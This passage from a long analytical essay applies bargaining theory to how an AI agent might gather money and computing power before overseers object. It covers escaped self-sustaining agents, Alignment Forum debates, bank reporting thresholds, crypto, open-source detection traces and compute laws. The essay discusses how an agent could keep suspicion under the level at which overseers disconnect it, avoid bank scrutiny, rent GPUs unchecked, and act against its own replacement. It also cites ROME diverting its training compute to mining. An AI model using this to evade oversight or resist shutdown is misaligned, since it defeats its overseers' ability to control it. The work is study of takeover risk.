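Some states get stronger because their rivals keep giving way. Fearon studied this in a later model, which Powell sets out in the 2006 paper. Two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. In the model, the weaker state never fights to stop this, as long as small concessions shift the balance only slightly. Each time, the rising state demands exactly the amount that leaves the weaker state indifferent between conceding and fighting, and the weaker state concedes.

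Permissions work much the same way. The retailer's agent asks for one more database, and the manager who grants it has slightly less control when the next request comes. But the strategy in Fearon's model requires perfect observer modelling, because the riser must know at every step how much its rival will tolerate. A real agent would have to guess, so it would grow slowly if it asked for too little and might lose everything if it asked for too much.

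The peaceful result can also fail if a single concession brings a sudden jump in strength. Powell's example is a mountain pass or a river that gives whoever controls it a military advantage. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, the pass has to be worth at least 11 points to make war certain. For an agent, the equivalent might be the power to approve its own requests. A manager who understood the significance of that concession would refuse it, but the request may look routine.

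### When rivals cannot see the growth

In the basic model, a decliner that tolerates slow growth can see how strong the riser is and gets something in return for its patience. The overseers of a concealed AI can't see its strength and don't know there is anything to bargain over, but the AI may happen to give them something in return anyway. If an agent's forecasts save the retailer $10,000 a week, the retailer will put up with a lot of extra processors, though it would be much less patient if it knew what they were for.

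Hiding strength can also make a settlement harder to reach, as Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its largely untested army had improved. It would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia saw no need to offer one. The Russians would have had no reason to believe the Japanese if they had announced that they were strong, and explaining how they planned to win would have given up the advantage of surprise and made winning harder.

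An AI with hidden processors likewise can't use them to bargain until it is ready to reveal them.

Rivals also react to what they only suspect. *Known Unknowns* (2014), a paper by Alexandre Debs and Monteiro that Monteiro summarizes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear programme. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because a state that knows it would be attacked doesn't invest. If they can't see it well, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present them with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on ambiguous evidence, and they sometimes attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

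Overseers of an AI have the same problem but a much cheaper remedy. Suppose that disconnecting the retailer's agent would cost $20,000 in missed deliveries, and that a hidden build-up would eventually cost $1 million. Disconnecting the agent is then worthwhile if the chance of a build-up exceeds 2%. An agent that relies on concealment therefore has to keep suspicion below that level, and one exposed build-up by another agent could raise suspicion of all of them above it. But a company that acted at this threshold might disconnect 49 harmless agents for every dangerous one, and its managers would probably abandon the policy long before they caught a dangerous agent.

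### Rivals who saw the growth and did little

States often respond more weakly than the theory implies. In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), the political scientist Randall Schweller called this underbalancing and looked for its causes inside the threatened state. Leaders have to agree that a threat exists and on what to do about it, then persuade the public to accept the sacrifices. Divided governments tend to take half-measures. The same could easily happen in a company where the security team distrusts an agent and the sales team depends on it.

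Powell's account of Britain in the 1930s, the familiar case, emphasises uncertainty about what Hitler wanted. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War became more likely as they learned more, because the evidence increasingly showed that no acceptable concession would be enough. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him." Germany's strength had been growing visibly for years, but evidence about its aims did more to provoke British opposition than any particular level of armament. By the same reasoning, an AI agent might hold 500 processors for months without opposition, then lose them all the day after somebody caught it lying.

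A quiet rival may also have already decided to act. The political scientist Jack Levy describes how German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Levy adds that a limited shift in power can prompt a preventive attack even if the rising power would never have overtaken its rival. A rising power that waits for signs of hostility before slowing down may therefore do so too late.

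China has tried to manage such reactions. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021), which draws on Communist Party texts, argues that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main threat after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Under a policy of hiding their capabilities and biding their time, they put off building aircraft carriers, which would have alarmed other countries, and invested in submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships at a distance. After the 2008 financial crisis they judged the United States to be weaker and became more assertive.

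China hid less than the slogan suggests. Its economic growth was in published statistics, and foreign companies made a great deal of money from it. Its leaders mostly tried to hide their ambitions and to make military purchases that would worry other governments less. This was observer modelling by people with decades of diplomatic experience. It is hard to tell how much it achieved, because trade and the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq gave Washington other reasons to leave China alone.

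William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that opposition can also fade when one state is far enough ahead. After the Cold War, the United States led in economic, military and technological power at once. No coalition could hope to match it without unacceptable sacrifices, so other states had more to gain by cooperating. On this view, a rising power faces serious resistance only after it becomes strong enough to be worth stopping and before it becomes too strong to stop.

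However, the United States never had to grow through that band as a newcomer. It was already one of two superpowers, and it gained its lead when the other collapsed. It was also an ocean away from most of the states that might have resisted, and few of them expected it to conquer them. An AI would have to get through the band while people could still disconnect it, or else skip it.

### Cortés and his allies

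Kokotajlo (2020) uses history to argue that a conqueror may need very little at the start. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* compares three early sixteenth-century conquests by small European forces. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo attributes their success to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have done the same. If small advantages were enough for these men, an AI might not need more power than the rest of the world combined.

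The Aztecs knew about Cortés early on, and his men once had to fight their way out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned with local allies. Kokotajlo puts his force for the final assault in May 1521 at about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. Anyone who measured the threat by counting only the Spaniards would have underestimated its size by a factor of at least 80.

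Cortés's allies included Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering rebellion against the Aztecs. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, since nobody could hold Cortés to his promises once he was strong. The Tlaxcalans helped him anyway, presumably because the Aztecs seemed the more pressing danger. An AI with little power of its own could likewise use the power of people who already had quarrels with others. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

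Critics replied that smallpox accounted for much of the conquistadors' success, because it had killed a large part of the population and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that it helped Cortés and Pizarro mainly by causing chaos. In the later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion. Others thought he had understated the technological gap, especially the effect of horses on armies that had never faced cavalry.

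The criticism about disease weakens the comparison for Mexico and Peru, because an AI can't count on an epidemic arriving at a convenient moment unless it causes one, as Sable does. But the argument about allies still holds, because the Tlaxcalans' reasons for joining Cortés didn't depend on smallpox. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) also argue on economic grounds that an escaped AI could start from a stronger position than its bank balance implies. They imagine an AI called Alice that escapes from Alpha, a company that spent a trillion dollars to create Alice and has at least a hundred times Alice's resources. They compare Alice to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. If the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every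 year, catching up would take about 13 years. With returns of 10% a year against the fund's 5%, it would take almost 200.

But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies has taken closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%. Alice has similarly taken itself, and Xu and Shulman estimate that a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy. By this measure, Alice is extremely wealthy before it acquires anything else.

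To collect the money, though, Alice has to tell a buyer what Alice is. The sale would immediately cross the salience threshold, and Alice would have to hope that the buyer preferred a dangerous partner to a stronger competitor. The Tlaxcalans made that choice, and a company losing to Alpha might make it too. Kokotajlo and another commenter objected to comparing resources at all, since money and equipment that Alpha nominally controls may be stolen or turned against it. This seems right for an AI that is very good at sabotage. For an AI that is worse at it, the comparison still gives some idea of the opposition it faces.

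### Sabotage between states competing over AI

Governments may also try to stop one another from gaining too much through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Governments would expect this and therefore not make such a bid.

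The proposal follows the logic of preventive war but replaces war with sabotage, which is less wasteful. In the earlier example, fighting wasted 10 points, and the declining state was sure to attack over a jump of more than 10. If sabotage wasted only 2, a jump of more than 2 would be enough. Sabotage therefore lowers the threshold for opposition, provided that it works and the other side doesn't escalate.

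Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, have questioned both conditions. A government may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a decisive lead, especially if the rival advances through better methods rather than larger buildings. The rival can also move its work to other sites, and an attack may start the war it was supposed to prevent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, private information and the inability to commit, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the inability to commit contributes more.

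By Debs and Monteiro's argument, governments that see each other's projects poorly will miss some dangerous ones and attack some harmless ones. An AI secretly expanding inside one country's data centres might look to another government like a national programme. That government could then launch an attack aimed at the AI's overseers, even if they hadn't noticed the expansion.

### How an AI differs from a rising state

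Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs. He expects bargaining to fail relatively often because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may rise suddenly. His remedies include better measurement and a cap on increases in capability. The cap fits the model because it limits the size of each step. But Goldstein confines the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, since much weaker systems pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with people.

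An AI that is still accumulating resources is often below that range, and it differs from a state in ways that mostly make it easier to oppose. Fearon's states have no authority above them, while an AI agent usually runs on computers whose owner can turn them off. The agent may have almost no chance of winning an open conflict, and its overseer may lose very little by stopping it. Under the model, an overseer who understood what was happening should act on even a small shift in power.

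The overseer can't make binding promises either. A company might promise not to retrain or delete an AI, but the company can change its mind, and the AI has no way to enforce the promise. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it is then the declining side, with a reason to act while it still can. Powell describes rebels in the same position, who fight while the government is temporarily weak because they don't trust it to keep its promises once it recovers. Such an AI might act before it had accumulated enough, which would lower its chances of success but could still do a lot of damage.

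Winning a war usually settles a dispute between states, at least for a while, but an overseer who shuts down an AI can't be sure of having found every copy. The overseer may have to repeat the shutdown many times, even if each one takes little effort.

Watching for those copies also costs money. In the 2006 paper, Powell notes that a state may go to war because deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A company that faced paying for monitoring indefinitely might likewise retire an agent that had done nothing wrong. It might also stop paying for the monitoring, which few states would risk doing with an armed rival next door.

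## Agents that pay their own way: how much money could be gathered before someone objects

A self-sustaining agent is an AI agent outside its developer's control that earns enough to pay for the computers it runs on. A company can switch off an agent it distrusts if the agent runs on the company's computers, but it can't switch off a copy that has escaped and earns the money to rent computers from somebody else. The escaped agent's customers, its bank and the companies that rent it hardware would be best placed to notice its growth, but none of them would be responsible for it.

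### The dispute over shutting them down

Most of the arguments about such agents came up in a discussion that began in May 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, opened it with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), which warned that people were neglecting the danger. If a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn more than that with it can save up for a second one, then a third, and its numbers grow exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to level off, but thought the agents might then persist like an endemic virus. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if the agents could also adapt to avoid detection and resist shutdown.

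Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, did not find this threat very convincing. The agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people trying to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, despite having far less computing power. Once they were spending large sums, they would have to fool the police as well. Ngo accepted that a superintelligent AI could do all this, but doubted that one of roughly human ability could.

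Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that these agents would have an enormous supply of fairly skilled labour, which no criminal group has ever had. Ngo answered that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He also thought that even if nobody could stop the agents from making money through crime, it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computers. Greenblatt doubted this, because the authorities would have to control who rents a standard machine with eight GPUs. Another participant had rented three of these machines the week before without any identity check.

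Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, made the most detailed case that the agents would survive. Many of the world's GPUs are untracked, and many sellers do little to check who is buying. If some countries imposed strict controls, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. Wijk also expected an operation of many independent groups to be as hard for governments to eliminate as insurgencies and hacker networks have been, even with a concerted effort.

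He didn't think the agents could get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, and he expected chips to become harder for them to get as manufacturers took more care over who bought new ones. He also didn't think survival alone would let them take over or cause serious damage. Ngo objected mostly to large operations, and never argued that the authorities could find every small one. Both positions are compatible with a few agents surviving indefinitely on small incomes and getting shut down if they grow.

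Whether that would matter depends on what everyone else is doing. Greenblatt worried mainly that governments might one day want to slow AI development, and that agents outside anyone's control would carry on regardless. He guessed that powerful AIs at large could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. During a slowdown, a small operation could become important because its competitors had stopped, much as Christiano's hypothetical company became dominant without acquiring anything new. Ngo replied that a world able to organise a slowdown could also throttle the agents. That seems likely to work through the agents' hardware suppliers, which are mostly ordinary businesses, but finding the last few agents is a different kind of task from telling known companies to pause.

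An agent might also avoid notice without planning to or modelling an observer. Segerie argued that natural selection would favour agents whose habits helped them survive, and mentioned a simulation in which organisms evolved to play dead to avoid elimination. People would shut down the agents they noticed, leaving the inconspicuous ones to make copies of themselves. Ngo considered arguments from natural selection fairly weak and had pointed out elsewhere that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed that evolution is slow, and said he expected most of the adaptation to come from people improving openly available models. Selection would also prepare agents poorly for new observers, since habits that had worked against banks might fail the first time a hardware supplier asked questions.

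Ngo added that researchers had introduced tests of replication mainly because they are concrete and easy to measure, and that Christiano regretted that many people now treated replication as a threat in itself. The testing has continued with *RepliBench*, in which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke autonomous replication into separate abilities so that the UK AI Security Institute could test for each.

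### What it costs to survive and grow

Greenblatt guessed that a very large model would need 8 to 12 machines with eight GPUs each, and Wijk used 20 in a rough calculation. At $1 per GPU per hour, that comes to between $560,000 and $1.4 million a year before the agent has grown at all. Ngo expected an operation spending millions of dollars on computing to attract the police, so an agent of this size would start only two or three doublings below that level. A model that fits on one machine would cost about $70,000 a year to run and have far more room to grow, though it would probably be worse at making money and at fooling people. Small models have improved a lot since 2024, which makes this cheaper option more worrying than it was.

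Wijk's 20 machines might produce about 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. If each working copy needs 50 a second, the agent can run 300 copies at once, and each has to earn only 53 cents an hour. The agent has to find work for all 300, however, and every job brings another customer who might complain or get curious, which supports Ngo's point about labour and detection. But each customer sees only a freelancer who charges very little, as Sable's customers did.

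In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin describes an escaped AI as one more AI startup, but one that must also hide its owners and its final goals. It could alternate between hiding, improving itself and gathering resources, but this would take it longer than an AI with unlimited computing power.

These burdens add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent spends $27,000 a week on 160 GPUs, earns $1.10 for every dollar it spends and reinvests the entire surplus. It will be spending $1 million a week after 38 weeks, or after 74 weeks if concealment uses up half the surplus. Now suppose that competing AI gets cheaper, so that the price of the same work halves each year while the agent's costs stay the same. Even if it spends nothing on concealment, the agent stops making a profit after about seven weeks, when it has grown by roughly half, and then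 it shrinks.

To avoid price competition, the agent has to improve itself, which uses computing power it could otherwise sell. Barnett's critics expected lawful AIs to face the same competition. An agent that lived off fraud would escape it, but its victims would have good reason to report it to the police.

### Reporting limits and suspicion at American banks

An agent paid in dollars will usually need a bank account, or a person who has one. For decades, American banks have had to report transactions that cross a published threshold and those they judge suspicious, so they show how differently the two rules affect someone trying to avoid attention. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, explains how the rules fit together in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

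The published reporting threshold is $10,000 in cash. If a customer's cash deposits or cash withdrawals total more than that in one business day, the bank must file a report, however innocent the transactions look. Arranging cash transactions to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring. It covers transactions of any amount, at one bank or several, over one day or many. The offence depends on the person's purpose, so they can commit it even with money they earned honestly. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or the structuring was part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

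Banks must also report a transaction, or a set of transactions, totaling $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it is designed to evade the reporting rules, among other grounds. The amount alone doesn't trigger a report, so the bank has to judge whether one of these grounds applies.

Whether a bank reports cash deposits just under $10,000 depends on why it thinks the customer chose those amounts. If a restaurant deposits $9,400 in cash every Monday because that is what it takes in over a weekend, the bank doesn't have to report it, since FinCEN says that being close to $10,000 is not enough on its own. If the bank learned that the restaurant was choosing the amounts to stay under $10,000, it would have to report the same deposits.

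An agent would only have to read the rule to stay below $10,000, but to avoid suspicion it would have to know what the bank considers normal for that kind of customer, what else the bank knows about this one, and what explanation the bank would find plausible. The answers vary because each bank is supposed to adjust its monitoring to its own customers and risks. An agent can't easily learn them by trial and error, because the law forbids banks to tell customers that they have filed a report about them, and an account that has worked smoothly for months may already have been reported several times.

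Relying on a published limit can also backfire, because an agent that kept every payment just below it would produce a pattern that makes people suspicious. To stay under the limit safely, the agent would therefore still need some idea of how observers would interpret its payments, at least where someone is looking for attempts to evade it.

The reports rarely lead to quick action. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN that financial institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicion reports in 2025. An official audit in 2024 found that law enforcement had opened only 5.4% of cash reports, and an older industry study found that about 4% of suspicion reports led to follow-up inquiries. If those rates still hold, investigators opened about 1.2 million of the 2025 cash reports and followed up on about 190,000 of the suspicion reports.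 Those shares are much larger than the 50 in 100,000 flagged transcripts that people read at Anthropic, but a new self-sustaining agent would still probably attract no inquiry after a single report.

A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it notices something suspicious, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. An agent whose funds grow by 10% a week would have about 50% more after 30 days and more than twice as much after 60. The bank can act sooner by closing the account, which is probably the more serious threat to an agent because it doesn't require anyone to prove a crime.

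The House Financial Services Committee wants banks to file fewer reports of suspicious activity, arguing that fear of penalties makes them file too many. Filing a report costs a bank far less than disconnecting a useful agent would cost a retailer, so it makes sense for banks to act on much weaker suspicion than a retailer would. But if banks file millions of reports on weak suspicion, each one becomes easier to ignore.

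The thresholds were still in force in June 2026, though Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported support from both parties for raising them. The cash threshold dates from the 1970s, and because of inflation since then, it now applies to far more ordinary transactions. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the $5,000 threshold to $10,000, then adjust both for inflation every five years.

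According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department might also consider how long a bank has known a customer. This is sensible for most customers, but it would formalise a tendency that Bollinger and colleagues found in people who oversee AI agents, which is to check less carefully as an agent proves useful. A patient agent would then face less scrutiny from both its bank and its overseers.

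### The rules that apply to electronic money

The $10,000 line would hardly affect a software agent, which has no banknotes to deposit. For electronic transfers, the United States has rules about collecting identifying information and passing it on with the payment, and EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) puts their threshold at $3,000. Officials had proposed cutting it to $250 for some cross-border transfers and, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, applying the requirements to cryptocurrency. They withdrew the plan in November 2026.

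A month earlier, the Treasury had dropped two other proposals, one on services that obscure where cryptocurrency came from and one on digital wallets that people hold without a bank or exchange (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). All three proposals were aimed at human criminals, but their withdrawal also leaves in place the regulatory gaps that an AI agent would be most likely to fall into, whether or not it was trying to hide.

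### Agents that already hold money

Many AI agents now have money to spend, nearly always because someone gave it to them. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, cite an estimate that as many as a million agents were already using blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Companies including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have built ways for agents to buy things for people through the ordinary financial system. A payment standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent for each request in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar.

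The best-known case is the agent Terminal of Truths. In 2024 somebody gave it a wallet containing a novelty cryptocurrency, $GOAT. The agent began promoting $GOAT online after people told it about the currency, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. Everyone who followed the story knew that an AI was getting rich, and the publicity helped push up the price, so the agent passed any reasonable salience threshold without provoking serious opposition.

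A million dollars held in this way is a weak guide to what a self-sustaining agent could keep. Terminal of Truths hadn't escaped from anyone. Its fortune also depended on other buyers' enthusiasm, so selling it all at once would probably have destroyed much of the value. But the case suggests that people don't object to an AI simply having money, though they would presumably have reacted differently if it had started buying computers to run copies of itself.

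Marino and Juels think harmful agents are more dangerous with cryptocurrency than with bank accounts. Banks can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but generally nobody can do this on a blockchain. The ledger shows the amounts and the addresses of sender and receiver, but not their names. An agent that traded cryptocurrency in a routine way might be impossible to tell from the many people and programs doing the same. Someone could watch its balance grow from $1,000 to $10 million without knowing it belonged to an AI.

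Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check who their customers are, and the companies behind major stablecoins can freeze particular holdings. Human criminals already exploit gaps in these controls. Marino and Juels suggest building limits into the agents themselves, such as caps on spending, a second signature for payments, and human approval when a transaction looks odd. These limits would help with an agent its owner still controls, but an escaped agent might well no longer have them.

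The paper acknowledges that a public ledger keeps a permanent record, so investigators who identify one address can often work backwards from it, and that checks at exchanges undermine the anonymity of anyone who cashes out. A single payment might therefore expose an agent's hidden fortune months later. To stay hidden, the agent would have to predict how future investigators will read today's records, which is considerably harder than predicting how a bank clerk will react to a transaction today.

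The decisive point for Ngo's claim about payments is that an agent can be stopped without freezing its money. A hardware company can refuse the sale or switch off the machine, even if the agent paid in a currency that no government controls. But the company needs a reason to do so, and a customer who pays on time doesn't give it one. Ngo seems right that it is easier to intervene through hardware suppliers than through payments, while Greenblatt and Wijk seem right that few suppliers were trying to intervene in 2024. Limits on chips and large training runs address part of this problem, but mostly at a much larger scale than 20 machines.

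### Whose money is it?

Any limit on what one agent may hold requires deciding what counts as one agent. The $10,000 rule adds up all transactions made in a day by or on behalf of the same person, so splitting a sum between two accounts doesn't avoid it. The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent, which can run as 300 copies that might each have their own account and customers.

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story about this. In 2030, a man lets an AI app improve his slow internet connection. The app makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and uses a group of cheap agents to look around the neighbourhood. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Investigators can't tell how many agents were involved or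 which one was responsible.

The article is by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also wrote the bargaining analysis of conflict between AIs and humans. It proposes a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". AIs would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each official action would need a secure digital certificate, which the AI manager could share with other AIs in limited form. Without the certificate, an action would have no legal effect and could not dispose of the A-corp's property.

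This would connect each action to a human owner, as bank identity checks do for payments. The paper also predicts that it would sort AIs into stable groups with shared goals. An AI manager that gave control of the A-corp's money and computing power to an AI with different aims might lose them, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Those that remained would be coherent enough to respond to fines and lawsuits, because paying damages would leave them with less for their own goals.

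The main benefit for monitoring accumulation would be that a bank or hardware company could record everything a group of copies owned under a single name. That would make a salience threshold much easier to set. The proposal doesn't limit how much an A-corp may own, though. One that earned its money honestly could become very large, and someone would still have to decide when it had too much.

A self-sustaining agent would also have no reason to register. The A-corp would restrict it only if suppliers refused to deal with agents that lacked a certificate, and its proposers think voluntary adoption would not be enough. Even then, the agent could find a human owner willing to lend a name without supervising it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August the Treasury ended the requirement for American companies to tell it who ultimately owns them.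 Banks still have to know their customers, but the government has one less record to compare with what customers tell the banks.

### What outsiders could detect

If banks and suppliers don't recognise a self-sustaining agent, someone else might. Bollinger and colleagues studied how much people could detect from open sources, which don't require secret collection or privileged access. They rated each of their 12 traces for how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. The ratings below are for the six traces most relevant to an agent that earns its own money.

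| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, in which an AI defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies appearing on other computers | Low, but high if regulators have access | High |
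| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Only the first two get the top rating on both measures. Copies spreading to other computers would be the most direct evidence of a self-sustaining agent, but this is the only one of the 12 traces rated low on feasibility. That rating rises to high if regulators can see cloud companies' data, so the difficulty is mostly getting permission. Inhuman speed has little value as evidence because it is easy to imitate and plenty of ordinary software also runs all night.

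The interviewees are confident in monitoring the few cloud providers that run leading models because agents that depend on those models have to contact the providers often. Such an agent sends a request for every step of its reasoning.

A self-sustaining agent can therefore run in two ways. It can pay one of these companies for access to a model, which is cheap enough to start with a few dollars, but the company can read its requests and close its account. Or it can run a model on hardware it rents or owns, as Wijk imagined, so that no model company sees its requests. It then needs between $70,000 and $1.4 million a year, on the earlier estimates, and has to deal with hardware suppliers instead. To stay both small and hidden, an agent will generally have to use a weaker model.

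Bollinger and colleagues say that open sources provide less information as agents move from cloud services to private machines, and are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence, such as companies' internal logs, is not public. Their ratings are based on the judgment of 14 interviewees, and nobody has checked the methods against a confirmed case, because there was none when the study appeared in June 2026. ROME, an experimental agent that diverted its training computers to mining cryptocurrency, shows that an AI may start gathering money without instructions, but it did so on its developers' machines.

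Searching conversations that users have shared publicly has worked on a large scale as a way to find AI misbehaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 of these conversations with AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. Some of that rise may come from more people using AI and posting about it. The method is well suited to detecting an agent with hundreds of customers, since only one of them has to publish a strange conversation, though somebody would still have to connect it with the agent's other customers.

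Bollinger and colleagues recommend that investigators focus for now on agents that institutions have deployed deliberately and that gradually exceed their operators' intentions. Ngo and Turchin reached a similar view for other reasons. Ngo was more worried about the millions of AIs that people would put in important positions than about escaped AIs, which would be struggling to survive. Turchin thought an escaped AI's main competitor would be one that pretended to be loyal to the owner of a large AI company, who would then give it everything it needed.

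An AI that works for an employer has none of the expenses in this section. The employer pays for the computers, supplies the bank account and passes the identity checks. If the employer also profits from the AI's work, it may see a growing bill as a reason to give the AI more resources.

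## Computing power: legal limits, a proposed cap on chip clusters, and smuggled processors

An agent with money will probably spend most of it on computing power, and several governments now have laws that apply above a fixed amount of computing power. These laws count only the arithmetic operations used to train a model, not those the model performs once it is in use. An agent could therefore rent 10,000 processors to run copies of itself without reaching any of these thresholds.

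### Whom the laws bind

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) sets the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

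The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts any further training the developer gives the model. A company that crosses it must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. Only these larger companies face the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

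New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The amended law follows California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the law applies to any such model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A new state office will be able to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

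All three laws put their duties on companies. California's requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including an AI evading its developer's control, if the AI could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. But the law defines a developer as a person who trains a model, so if an escaped agent trained its own successor with 10²⁶ operations, it isn't clear that anyone would have to report it.

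The California law comes closest to covering accumulation in its list of reportable incidents. A company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it in order to undermine its monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company must judge whether the risk is materially higher, so this requirement again depends on judged suspicion. The company would not have to report a model that openly asked for more processors and got them, or an escaped copy that had hurt nobody and deceived nobody at the company.

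From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Definitions that meet these tests make the law fairer, but they also make the law's threshold easy to stay under, because an AI agent would need to count its computing operations but would hardly need to predict how anyone would behave.

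### What a given number of processors can do

Suppose each processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and training uses 40% of this capacity. Sixteen processors would then perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and need about 500 years to reach 10²⁶. With 10,000 processors, it would take about ten months.

| Processors, all used for training | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
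|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 160, as in Wijk's estimate for an escaped AI | 2 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
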